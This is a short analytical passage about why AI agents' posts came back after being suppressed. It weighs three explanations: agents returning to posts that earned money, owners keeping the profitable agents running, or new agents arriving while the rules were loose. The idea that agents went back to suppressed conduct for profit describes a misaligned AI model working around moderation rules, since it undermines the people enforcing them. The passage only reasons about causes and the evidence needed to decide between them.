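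A pattern may return after suppression because of what it achieves. The agents that had made money from these posts may have gone back to them, or their owners may have kept the profitable agents running and shut down the rest. But the second wave may equally have come from new agents with no such history that arrived while the rules were loose. To decide between these explanations, an investigator would have to know which agents posted the second wave, who set them up, and whether the first wave made money.
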